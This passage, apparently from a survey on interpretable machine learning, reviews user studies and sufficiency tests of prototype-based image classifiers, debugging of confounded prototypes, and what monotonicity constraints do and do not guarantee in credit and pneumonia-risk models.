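In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The distinction results in the table cover only photographs that the network classified correctly. All figures are percentages.

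| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet had the largest gap between how often they believed correct and wrong predictions, about 20 percentage points, compared with 3 for ProtoTree. Grad-CAM did better than both prototype networks in the distinction task, so being interpretable by design gave them no advantage there.

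An explanation is most valuable when the network is wrong but the user could still find the right answer. When the network had misclassified a photograph, participants picked the correct species 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues did not run this test for ProtoPNet or ProtoTree.

When asked to find the first step in ProtoTree's explanation that they disagreed with, participants judged its predictions correctly only 52.8% of the time, no better than chance. The problem is more likely the comparisons within the tree than confusion about decision trees, because participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly.

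To keep the tasks manageable, Kim and colleagues left out most of the numbers in ProtoPNet's explanations and let participants decide only the last two steps of ProtoTree's. Davoodi and colleagues consider the ProtoTree tasks adequate because they keep that network's tree structure. They object to the ProtoPNet tasks because these sort the prototypes by class and hide the activation values, and such networks don't reach a decision that way. In their own version, participants saw ten matches in order of strength, each with a relative confidence and a number representing the class, and then guessed which class the network had chosen.

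Participants guessed correctly for 96.0% of ProtoPNet's explanations, 92.9% of TesNet's, 89.9% of Deformable ProtoPNet's and 85.4% of SPARROW's. They did so for only 48.8% of ProtoPool's, because its prototypes belong to several classes and each one came with three class numbers. Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs for which the ten prototypes alone led the network to the same prediction.

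A participant could do well at this task without looking at the pictures. If the strongest match and six others carry the number 41, then 41 is a good guess. This explains how people could predict ProtoPNet's decisions so well while accepting only 40.4% of its matches. They understood how the network adds up its evidence, even when they disagreed with it. The task also counts a guess as correct when it agrees with the network, even if the network is wrong, so it does not measure whether people can spot errors.

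People may value an explanation that does not help them much. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars. After participants learned their task scores, they rated their understanding of the method lower.

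### Do people make better decisions?

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a prototype network helps medical staff. Intensive care units use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, to detect seizures and similar patterns that can cause harm. The network, ProtoPMed-EEG, sorts recordings into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other".

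ProtoPMed-EEG compares whole recordings, so its explanations don't use boxes. Each prototype is a real recording, chosen from 10,641 candidates that at least 20 experts had labelled. Some prototypes represent patterns that fall between two classes.

Eight of the thirteen people invited to the trial completed it. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors, none of them EEG experts. Each participant classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without. A random split determined who got the help first. With help, participants saw each recording beside one similar prototype and a bar chart of the network's predictions for the six classes.

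Average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight participants improved significantly. Their average time per recording rose from 25 to 32 seconds. They agreed with one another on 62% of recordings, up from 47%.

The trial provides evidence that the complete display improves decisions, but does not isolate the effect of the prototype. Someone who ignored the prototype and copied the tallest bar would also benefit from an accurate network. A third condition with only the bar chart would be needed to separate the two effects. The average also does not show whether participants recognised the network's mistakes. Barnett and colleagues chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, so the gain might differ for more ambiguous ones.

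Such ambiguity is common in this field. When Barnett and colleagues collected expert labels for the full data set, two experts agreed only 52% of the time on average. So for many recordings there may be no single human judgement of similarity for a network to match.

### Explaining what made the match

One response to the mismatch is to tell the reader which visual features produced a score. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, do this by altering a photograph and measuring how the score changes. They test five characteristics:

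- For hue, they shift the colours, so that a blue bird becomes purple.
- For saturation, they blend the photograph with a grey version of itself.
- For contrast, they blend it with a uniform grey.
- For shape, they bend the image along a wave.
- For texture, they apply a noise filter that smooths fine detail.

The local importance of a characteristic is the drop in the prototype's score when that characteristic changes, with the grid position held fixed. The global importance combines the drops from all training photographs:

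$$\phi_{\text{local}} = g_k - \hat g_k, \qquad \phi_{\text{global}} = \frac{\sum_k (g_k - \hat g_k)\, g_k}{\sum_k g_k}$$

where $g_k$ is the score for photograph $k$ and $\hat g_k$ is the score after the change. The weighting gives little influence to photographs that don't contain the prototype. Suppose a shift in hue lowers the score from 4.0 to 1.5 in a photograph that contains it and from 0.5 to 0.4 in one that does not. The plain average of the drops is 1.3, but the weighted average is 2.23, much closer to the drop in the photograph that matters.

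Nauta and colleagues applied the method to a ProtoPNet and found several prototypes that a reader could easily misinterpret. One shows a bird's webbed red feet, but hue mattered a lot and shape mattered little, and the prototype also matched red feet on birds of other species. Another shows a red eye, but hue mattered little. The photographs of other species that scored highly on it had dark and light stripes around the eye.

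Someone who saw only the pictures would probably have expected the similarity to depend on webbed feet and red eyes. The importance scores correct that expectation, but they don't make the network's similarity more like a person's. A separate method computes them after training, though it measures the effect on the actual similarity score instead of estimating it with a surrogate.

The method can find only the characteristics on its list. The list does not include compression traces, but the noise filter might remove some of them and make texture appear important. The characteristics also overlap, because smoothing an image can blur its shapes. Nauta and colleagues say that their global scores also apply to new photographs, because the scores from training and test images do not differ significantly. But they report extremely small p-values for this comparison, which would normally indicate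 a difference. They did not test whether the scores help people predict what a prototype will match.

### Changing the prototypes

Another response is to build the distinction into the network itself. LucidPPN (Pach, Rymarczyk and colleagues, 2024) has separate prototypes for colour and for the other visual features, though it does not separate shape from texture. It also links prototypes to recognisable parts of the object, so that a user can see, for example, that two species differ mainly in the colour of their bellies. Pach and colleagues report that these prototypes are less ambiguous and easier for users to understand.

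YoursProtoP, the method for splitting inconsistent PIP-Net prototypes, lets users decide which patches belong together. After copying the channel, it trains the original channel $e$ and its copy $e'$ with the loss

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -\log p_e & \text{for patches in the user's first group}\\ -\log p_{e'} & \text{for patches in the second group}\\ \alpha\,[\,h(p_e) + h(p_{e'})\,] & \text{for other patches}\end{cases}$$

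where $p_e$ and $p_{e'}$ are the two channels' activations, $\alpha$ is a weight, and $h(p) = \max\{0, -\log(1-p) - \kappa\}$. The first two lines raise the activation of the chosen channel. Since PIP-Net's softmax makes all channels compete, this also tends to lower the activation of the other. The third line keeps both channels quiet on unrelated patches. With κ at 0.1, the penalty stops once an activation falls below about 0.095.

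Michalski and colleagues tested the method with 54 people, 18 each for photographs of birds, cars and pets. Each participant saw the ten prototypes that an automatic search had ranked as most inconsistent, sorted those prototypes' patches into groups, and then judged the new prototypes. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Photographs | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Split prototypes judged more consistent | Agreement between users on the groups |
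|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7 | 88.3 | 89 |
| Cars | 86.1 | 84.2 | 87 |
| Pets | 70.6 | 80.4 | 50 |

The task took between six and ten minutes on average. In a separate test on the birds, with groups chosen automatically, splitting ten prototypes raised purity from 0.84 to 0.90, while accuracy stayed at 84.3%. But on computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased.

Participants judged the results of their own sorting and had no comparison, such as a random split, so they may have been inclined to see an improvement. They rated only whether the patches belonged together, not whether the new prototypes helped them understand or check a prediction.

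Agreement on pets may have been low because some of those prototypes mixed more than two features, while YoursProtoP splits a prototype into only two at a time. The low agreement also shows a limit of adapting prototypes to one user, because another user may group the same patches differently.

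## Do the prototypes shown account for the decision?

ProtoPNet computes 2,000 similarity scores for a photograph of a bird, but its explanation shows only a few of the highest. According to the fourth premise of the argument for prototype networks, these few account for the decision. That could mean that they guarantee the prediction, that the prediction would change without them, or that they supply most of the winning class's logit. Prototypes can meet one of these conditions without meeting another.

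### One explanation, two penguins

Soria and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has five prototypes, and the table gives their weights and their scores for two images.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, first image | Score, second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
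| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For the first image, the logits are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. An explanation based only on the highest-scoring prototype would be "it shows a royal beak". In the second image, the royal beak has the same score and is still the highest, so the explanation would be the same. But the logits are now 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts an emperor penguin.

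The explanation therefore isn't sufficient in the sense defined earlier, because two inputs can have the same explanation but get different predictions. The second set of scores is hypothetical, though a photograph of both species side by side might produce similar ones.

### Adding prototypes until the class cannot change

Soria and colleagues propose Abductive Latent Explanations, which list enough facts about the scores or latent patches to guarantee the prediction. Their simplest method lists prototypes one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. It stops when the listed prototypes' actual scores guarantee the class, even if every other prototype could have any score from 0 up to the lowest score on the list.

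Checking every permitted combination is unnecessary, because the last layer is a weighted sum and the worst case is easy to find. For each rival class, the method gives an unlisted prototype the maximum permitted score if its weight favours the rival, and 0 if its weight favours the predicted class. With no constants in the last layer, the predicted class $c$ is safe from rival $k$ if

$$\sum_{j\ \text{listed}} (w_{cj}-w_{kj})\,s_j \;+\; m\sum_{j\ \text{unlisted}} \min(0,\ w_{cj}-w_{kj}) \;\ge\; 0$$

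where $s_j$ is a prototype's score, the $w$s are its weights for the two classes, and $m$ is the lowest listed score.

In the first penguin image, if only the royal beak is listed, every other score could be as high as 8. In the worst case, the emperor's logit would be 216 and the royal's 120, so the beak alone does not guarantee the prediction. Adding the next prototype, the emperor's neck patch with a score of 3, limits every unlisted score to 3. The worst case is then 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so the two prototypes together guarantee the prediction "royal penguin".

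The neck patch has a weight of 0 for the royal penguin, so it adds nothing to the winning logit. It is on the list because its low score limits the remaining scores, and the two together rule out the emperor penguin.

Another method uses distances between prototypes. If a latent patch is 0.1 from the royal-beak prototype, and that prototype is 1 from the emperor-beak prototype, then the patch must be between 0.9 and 1.1 from the emperor-beak prototype. With ProtoPNet's formula and ε at 0.0001, the patch's emperor-beak score must be between 0.60 and 0.80. The method adds pairs of patches and prototypes until these limits guarantee the class, then removes any pair that isn't needed for the guarantee.

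### How long the explanations are

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows how many top-ranked prototypes the simplest method needed on average.

| Collection | Prototypes at the start | Needed, all predictions | Needed, correct predictions | Needed, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
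| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB birds | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

The distance method gave shorter explanations on some datasets of small images. For correct predictions on CIFAR-10, it needed 6.6 pairs on average. On the bird images, it needed 671 pairs for correct predictions. For wrong ones, it needed all 98,000 pairs, which match each of the 49 patches with each of the 2,000 prototypes.

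Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of these networks' original explanations are misleading, because on every collection except MNIST, explanations need more than the usual ten prototypes on average. But an average can't establish this, because a few very long explanations could raise it above ten even if most needed fewer. This could be the case for correctly classified cars, where the average is only 12.3. The conclusion is much more plausible for the birds, where the average is 217.

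### What a long explanation shows

The full list of 2,000 scores always determines the decision, because the logits depend on nothing else. The result concerns what a reader can infer from part of the list, so it doesn't contradict the first premise of the argument.

The proof may also cover cases the network never encounters. In the worst case for the birds, hundreds of unlisted prototypes reach the maximum permitted score at once. Perhaps no real photograph could produce those scores, and the method doesn't check whether any could. An explanation that passes this worst-case test is sufficient, but a shorter one that fails it might still hold for every real photograph, so the sizes in the table may be larger than necessary. Soria and colleagues add that numerical errors in distance calculations sometimes forced them to use looser limits, which may also have affected the sizes.

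Suppose, for simplicity, that each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for all others. If the ten highest scores all belong to the predicted species, those ten prototypes are a sufficient explanation, because none of a rival's ten prototypes can score higher than the lowest of these. The explanation gets longer when prototypes of other species score higher than some of the predicted species' own. With ten prototypes per species, a list of 217 must include prototypes from at least 21 other species. Much of the list therefore serves to show that rivals did not score higher, like the neck patch in the penguin example.

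So a length of 217 means that a reader who sees only ten scores has no proof that the answer would hold whatever the other scores were. It doesn't mean that each of the 217 resemblances made an important contribution. Wrong predictions probably need longer lists because the winning class often leads by less. Soria and colleagues suggest using length as a sign of uncertainty, but acknowledge that people arguably can't interpret explanations this long.

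### Removing the top prototypes

A prototype can be necessary for a decision without being sufficient, as the royal beak is in the first penguin image. Setting the beak's score to 0 lowers the royal's logit from 115 to 35, below the emperor's 47.

Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of test to several trained networks in *Beyond Patches*. Their measure F(n) is the loss in performance after removing an image's top *n* prototypes from the calculation. They rank prototypes either by score or by contribution, which is the score multiplied by its weight. The table gives their results for bird photographs, including those for their own network, PCMNet.

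| Network | F(1), by score | F(5), by score | F(1), by contribution | F(5), by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.2 | 52.0 | 9.4 | 75.5 |
| PIP-Net with ConvNeXt backbone | 0.0 | 54.1 | 5.1 | 92.8 |
| PIP-Net with ResNet50 backbone | 0.1 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 89.8 |
| PCMNet | 41.8 | 75.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 |

Alehdaghi and colleagues describe the loss as a drop in confidence in one place and a drop in accuracy in another. The figures cannot be percentage points of accuracy, because PIP-Net's loss of 92.8 is larger than its original accuracy of 85.0%. They may be percentages of the original accuracy or confidence.

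On either reading, a few prototypes matter a great deal. Removing the five largest contributions caused a drop of 75.5% for ProtoPNet, but only 5.7% for an ordinary ResNet50, which has features instead of prototypes. This is the best evidence for showing a short list. It is consistent with the long lists that Soria and colleagues found, because removing five prototypes can change a prediction even when those five aren't enough to guarantee it.

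How the prototypes are ranked also matters. For PIP-Net with ResNet50, removing the five highest-scoring prototypes caused a 2.4% drop, while removing the five with the largest contributions caused an 89.8% drop. Many of the highest-scoring prototypes must therefore have little or no weight for the predicted class, and a display ordered by score alone could begin with prototypes that hardly affected the decision.

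Alehdaghi and colleagues treat a larger loss as a sign of greater faithfulness, but networks that rely on very few prototypes also score higher on this measure. A network that weighed ten prototypes equally and displayed all ten would show its computation faithfully, yet it would lose little when one was removed. PCMNet's own results show this effect. Removing the top concept from bird images caused a loss of 71.4% with four object parts and 53.0% with eight.

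The first premise is also false for PCMNet. The model finds flexible regions, such as a car's lights or fenders, and compares them with typical examples from each class. But it also feeds features from outside those regions directly into the class scores, so the scores don't depend only on the comparisons.

### How much of the score the display covers

Turbé and colleagues propose that every explanation include its Score Explained by Composition (SEC), the share of the predicted class's total score that comes from the prototypes displayed. For the first penguin image, the royal beak contributes 80 of the royal's 115 points, so an explanation that shows only the beak has an SEC of 70%. But the second image shows that the beak doesn't guarantee the prediction, because the prediction also depends on the rival class's score, which SEC leaves out.

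Turbé and colleagues write that most explanations from prototype networks display three or four prototypes, which often contribute less than 50% of the final score. They don't attribute this figure to a particular model. The highest count they report is for ProtoViT, which used an average of 504 prototypes with non-zero importance on computer-generated birds. Their own ProtoFM used an average of six per image on the bird photographs, with 74 in total.

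SEC is easiest to interpret when no contribution is negative, as in ProtoFM. In the earlier worked example of a ProtoPNet, class A's two prototypes added 3.74 to its logit and the other two prototypes subtracted 0.93, leaving 2.80. An explanation showing only class A's prototypes would have an SEC of 134%.

A short explanation can also miss what separates one class from another. PIP-Net uses only about four prototypes per bird photograph, and Turbé and colleagues found these prototypes very consistent. Yet PIP-Net scored zero on a test of whether explanations identify the features that distinguish the classes of computer-generated birds.

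### A shortcut in skin photographs

Editing a network is another way to test its explanations. If a displayed prototype contributes to a decision, deleting it should change the network's behaviour predictably. This test is especially useful when the prototype represents a confound.

Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, trained PIP-Net to tell malignant from benign skin lesions using images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Half of the benign images include coloured patches, which are colour calibration charts, and none of the malignant images do. A network can therefore learn a known shortcut, that a coloured patch means "benign".

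PIP-Net classified 94.1% of the test images correctly, but always answering "benign" would have scored 88.3%. It recognised 97.7% of the benign lesions and only 67.0% of the malignant ones. These figures do not measure the harm the shortcut could do, because the malignant test images have no coloured patches either. The harm would arise if a doctor photographed a malignant lesion next to a calibration chart.

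A reader who finds a prototype of a coloured patch among the evidence for "benign" can spot this risk without such a photograph. PIP-Net's weights are never negative, so disabling that prototype removes evidence for "benign" and leaves the other contributions unchanged. Nauta and colleagues report that people can correct PIP-Net's reasoning by disabling unwanted prototypes, with no retraining. Checking the prototypes is manageable but takes some work, since the skin network has 119 with a non-zero weight and uses about 14 of them per image.

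Inspecting prototypes also revealed problems in X-ray collections. In one collection of bone X-rays, a prototype for "normal" showed rotated text. In a hospital's ankle X-rays, a prototype for "fracture" showed casts and splints. Those images came from follow-up visits and should have been excluded, because a cast means someone has already diagnosed a fracture.

### Training a network to forget

ProtoPDebug, the method in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, retrains a ProtoPNet after a person has judged its prototypes. In one example, every training photograph of a seabird called the crested auklet has an added blue square. The network learns the square as an auklet prototype. It then fails to recognise auklets without squares and mistakes other birds with squares for auklets.

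ProtoPDebug shows the user the training images that activate each prototype most. If an activation looks confounded, ProtoPDebug cuts out the box that contains 95% of it, uses the backbone to convert the cut-out into a vector, and adds that vector to a set of forbidden concepts. The user can forbid a concept for one class or for all of them. Snow, for example, may be valid evidence for "winter" but not for "wolf". The user can also mark good prototypes as valid concepts to keep.

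Retraining adds two terms to the loss, a forgetting loss and a remembering loss:

$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\max_{p\in P_k,\ f\in F_k}\text{act}(p,f), \qquad \ell_{\text{rem}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\min_{p\in P_k,\ v\in V_k}\text{act}(p,v)$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $P_k$ contains the prototypes of class $k$, $F_k$ its forbidden concepts and $V_k$ its valid ones, and act is the similarity score. The first term penalises the strongest match between a class's prototypes and its forbidden concepts. The second rewards raising the weakest match between those prototypes and the valid concepts. The user then inspects the new prototypes, and the process repeats until no confounds remain.

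With ProtoPDebug, one judgement about a blue square applies to every image that contains one, whereas IAIA-BL, the mammogram network described earlier, needs regions marked on individual images. But ProtoPDebug takes its cut-outs from the enlarged activation map, which can mark the wrong place, so a user may forbid something the prototype wasn't responding to. Elhadri and colleagues add that people find it hard to judge a prototype that mixes several concepts.

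ProtoPDebug is also a poor test of any single prototype's causal effect. Retraining can change the backbone and all the prototypes at once, so better predictions afterwards don't show that the forbidden prototype caused the errors.

### Choosing among equally good models

Proto-RSet, the method in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, makes a narrower change, keeping the backbone and prototypes fixed and varying only the weights of the last layer. Each prototype may count only towards its own class. The method then looks for all sets of weights that give a model almost as good as the best one. Researchers call this collection of models a Rashomon set.

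Training the last layer is a convex problem with one lowest point, $w^*$. Near that point, a quadratic formula approximates the loss, so the acceptable weights form an ellipsoid:

$$(w-w^*)^{\top} H\,(w-w^*) \;\le\; 2\,\big(\theta-\ell(w^*)\big)$$

where $\ell(w^*)$ is the lowest loss, $\theta$ is the highest loss the user will accept, and $H$ is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss rises in each direction. To delete prototype $j$, Proto-RSet keeps only the part of the ellipsoid where $w_j = 0$. If there is none, it reports that the prototype cannot be removed within the accepted loss.

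Deleting a prototype this way also readjusts the other weights. In one example, removing prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight of prototype 415, although the two looked fairly different. Across three image collections and six backbones, Proto-RSet removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes without lowering test accuracy. An explanation may therefore correctly identify a prototype as decisive in this network, even though an equally accurate network could use other evidence instead.

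The paper that introduced Proto-RSet includes a test with 31 people recruited online. A coloured square was added to the training photographs of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species, and a ProtoPNet was trained. Participants were asked to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. They removed 80.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 44.6, so some must have missed prototypes or removed too many. The table compares four ways of carrying out their deletions.

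| Method | Computing time, minutes | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| Set to zero, then retrain the last layer | 8.4 | −0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 |

ProtoPDebug's results varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points, compared with 0.7 for Proto-RSet. Retraining the last layer preserved accuracy almost as well as Proto-RSet, but it only penalised the weights of the deleted prototypes, so some of them came back.

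These results show that people can quickly find and remove many suspicious prototypes, but not that the corrected network ignores the squares. Proto-RSet leaves the backbone unchanged, and a latent patch at the bird's head can depend on pixels far from the head, including those of a square, so a head prototype could still respond to a square. Adding squares to new photographs and checking whether the predictions change would test this directly.

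A second trial used HAM10000, a collection of images of seven types of skin lesion. The researchers judged that 10 of a network's 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Proto-RSet removed nine of them, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. It could not remove the tenth, which seemed to be confounded. When the researchers deleted it anyway and repeated the other removals, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

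The fall is strong evidence that the network relied on the tenth prototype. The researchers present the warning as an advantage because it prevents an unexpected loss of accuracy. But Proto-RSet measures acceptable loss on the training data, where a shortcut can be useful because it accompanies the right answer. If the tenth prototype is a confound, the warning is a reason to distrust the network's 71.0% rather than to keep the prototype.

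## What monotonicity says about a model and what it leaves open

A lender that uses a monotonic network can guarantee applicants that, all else equal, a higher income never lowers their credit score. Readers can easily take this simple guarantee to mean more than it does, and it helps only if the assumed direction of the relationship is right.

### The definition

A function of one input is monotone if its output never falls when the input rises. With several inputs, it is less obvious what "higher" means. As Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019) note in *MonoNet*, there are several ways to order lists of numbers. The usual one compares them component by component:

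$$a \le b \quad\text{means}\quad a_i \le b_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

A function $f$ is monotone if $a \le b$ always implies $f(a) \le f(b)$. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) uses the same definition for classifiers with ordered classes, such as grades from F to A.

Suppose the credit score depends on income and on the number of years without a missed payment. If the score is monotone, an applicant with €40,000 and five years can't score lower than one with €30,000 and three years. This follows from monotonicity in each input separately, because raising the income from €30,000 to €40,000 doesn't lower the score, and neither does then raising the years from three to five.

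Debt should work in the opposite direction, so the score should never rise when debt rises. Decreasing functions need no separate theory, because reversing the sign of an input reverses the direction of its effect. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) therefore deals only with increasing functions.

For some inputs, the lender may not want to impose any direction. Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, give the number of years in one's current position as an example. A partially monotone function has constrained inputs $u$ and unconstrained inputs $w$, and satisfies

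$$f(u, w) \le f(u', w) \quad\text{whenever}\quad u \le u'$$

The unconstrained inputs are the same on both sides, which is part of what "all else equal" means. If $f$ is smooth, the condition holds exactly when the slope of $f$ in every constrained input is at least zero at every point.

Strict monotonicity requires the output to rise whenever a constrained input rises, while ordinary monotonicity also allows it to stay the same. A lender's scoring model that ignores income therefore still satisfies the ordinary requirement that a higher income never lowers the score.

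### Linear, additive and causal models

Unlike a linear score, a monotone score can change by different amounts for each extra euro of income. Suppose the lender gives 300 points for an income below €20,000, 500 points for one between €20,000 and €40,000, and 600 points for anything higher. The score never falls as income rises, but a raise from €19,000 to €21,000 adds 200 points, while a raise from €25,000 to €35,000 adds nothing.

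A monotone score also doesn't have to be additive. An additive function is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so the effect of an input doesn't depend on the others. Suppose the lender starts everyone at 300 points and adds 5 points per €1,000 of income for applicants with a clean payment record, but only 2 points for everyone else. This score is monotone in both income and payment record, but it isn't additive, because an extra €10,000 of income adds 50 points for an applicant with a clean record and 20 for anyone else.

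Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that monotonicity lets a reader reason about one input independently of the others, much as in a linear model. This is true of the direction of an input's effect, but the size of the effect can still depend on the other inputs.

Monotonicity doesn't establish that an input causes the outcome either. Suppose people with secure jobs tend to earn more and repay more reliably, but the lender has no data on job security. A score that rises with income would then predict repayment well even if income itself had no effect on it. Doubling a borrower's pay would raise the score without making default any less likely.

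Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) similarly warn in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, which fits additive models with some interactions between pairs of inputs, that adding or removing an input and retraining the model could change the graphs for the other inputs. A monotonicity constraint would stop a graph from changing direction, but the relationship it shows would still be a correlation.

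### Applicants the definition does not rank

Suppose Ana earns €50,000 and owes €10,000, while Ben earns €40,000 and owes €5,000. Ana has the higher income, but Ben has the lower debt, so the two are incomparable, and a monotone score can rank either of them first. For example, income minus debt and income minus three times debt are both monotone in both inputs. In thousands of euros, the first score gives Ana 40 and Ben 35, while the second gives Ana 20 and Ben 25.

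Most pairs of applicants soon become incomparable as the number of constrained inputs grows. If $n$ inputs vary independently and never tie, the chance that two random applicants are comparable, meaning that one is better in every input, is $2^{1-n}$. That is 50% for two inputs, 3% for six and 0.2% for ten. Comparable pairs are more common when inputs tend to be good or bad together, and rarer when the model also has unconstrained inputs, because the two applicants must have exactly the same values for those.

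The guarantee therefore applies mostly to comparisons between an applicant and a hypothetical version of the same applicant. But real changes often affect several inputs at once. Someone who moves to a better-paid job also goes back to zero years in their current position, so their score could fall even though the model is monotonic in income.

Some incomparable pairs have an obvious order that the definition doesn't capture. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, invent a model that predicts default risk from the number of payments more than 60 days late and the number 30 to 59 days late. The predicted risk is 0.3 for one payment more than 60 days late and 0.4 for two. For payments 30 to 59 days late, it is 0.2 for one and 0.3 for two. The training data contain no borrower with one of each.

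An additive model that is monotone in both counts can fit these data perfectly. But it gives a borrower with one late payment of each kind a risk of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and a borrower with two of the serious kind a risk of only 0.4. The first borrower could lower their predicted risk by letting the shorter delay run past 60 days.

To prevent this, Chen and Ye add a rule called strong pairwise monotonicity. If $x_\beta$ counts the more serious events and $x_\gamma$ the less serious ones, then for any increase $c$ and any fixed values $w$ of the other inputs,

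$$f(x_\beta,\ x_\gamma + c,\ w) \le f(x_\beta + c,\ x_\gamma,\ w)$$

A weaker version applies only when $x_\beta = x_\gamma$. Chen and Ye use it to compare missed payments in the last two years with older ones, because the effect of one more missed payment depends on how many there already are.

The strong rule is hard to combine with an additive model because it requires the flattest part of the curve for serious events to be at least as steep as the steepest part of the curve for less serious delays. If the curve for serious events levels off anywhere, the other curve has to be flat everywhere, and the less serious delays would have no effect. Chen and Ye therefore let such inputs interact.

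### When the data point the wrong way

Designers who impose a direction on an input's effect are claiming to know something that the data might contradict. The best-known case in which they would be right comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. According to Caruana and colleagues, one of the models, a set of readable rules, included the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk.

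The pattern in the data was real: hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But if a hospital had used the model to decide which patients to treat as outpatients, it might have denied these patients the care that kept their risk low. Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern in their own model, trained on data from that project covering 14,199 patients. They could repair the model by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk.

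A constraint that asthma never lowers the predicted risk would also remove the error, but it probably wouldn't produce the correct risk. Since the effect in the data is negative, training would tend to set it to zero, the nearest permitted value. The model would then treat a patient with asthma like an otherwise identical patient without it. But Caruana and colleagues write that patients with asthma are at much higher risk if they are not hospitalised. Strict monotonicity would hardly help, because a tiny positive effect would satisfy it.

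The model might also pick up some of the same error from other inputs, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could partly reveal who has asthma. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive care was again the reason.

The designers would have to constrain all of these inputs, so they would need to suspect the problem in advance. The original project rejected its neural networks, its most accurate models, for a related reason. The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. A constraint corrects only the errors that designers anticipate, whereas people may also find other errors in a model whose graphs they can read.

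### When no single direction is right

The pneumonia data also contain relationships that a monotonicity constraint would distort. In Caruana and colleagues' model, the risk of death is low for body temperatures between 36°C and 40°C, somewhat higher between 32°C and 36°C, and much higher above 40.5°C. A designer who knew only that fever is dangerous might require the predicted risk never to fall as temperature rises, and the model would then predict the wrong risk for patients with low temperatures.

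Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 patients have a low temperature and 20% of them die, while 900 have a temperature in the middle range and 10% of them die. The constrained model cannot give the cold patients a higher risk than the others. Under that constraint, predicting 11% for both groups gives the smallest squared error. This nearly halves the predicted risk for the cold patients but hardly changes the other 900 predictions, so the mistake might barely affect a measure of average accuracy.

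If designers know that a relationship is U-shaped, they can replace the input with two. For example, they could replace temperature with degrees below 36°C and degrees above 40°C, each of which can only raise the risk.

The direction of an input's effect can also depend on another input. In Caruana and colleagues' model, the term that combines age and cancer falls with age for patients who have cancer and rises with age for those who don't. The model adds this term to a general age term that rises with age, so the total effect of age may not reverse for patients with cancer. But a monotonicity constraint on age would rule out a reversal even if it were real.

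The way a hospital records an input can also make a sensible monotonic rule misleading. For 91% of the patients, the recorded heart rate is 0, a code for rates that were normal or not measured. Among the remaining patients, risk was high for rates of 10 to 30. A very slow heart rate does become less dangerous as it rises towards normal, but if designers applied that rule to the recorded numbers, the model would have to rate a patient coded 0 as at least as endangered as one with a heart rate of 20.

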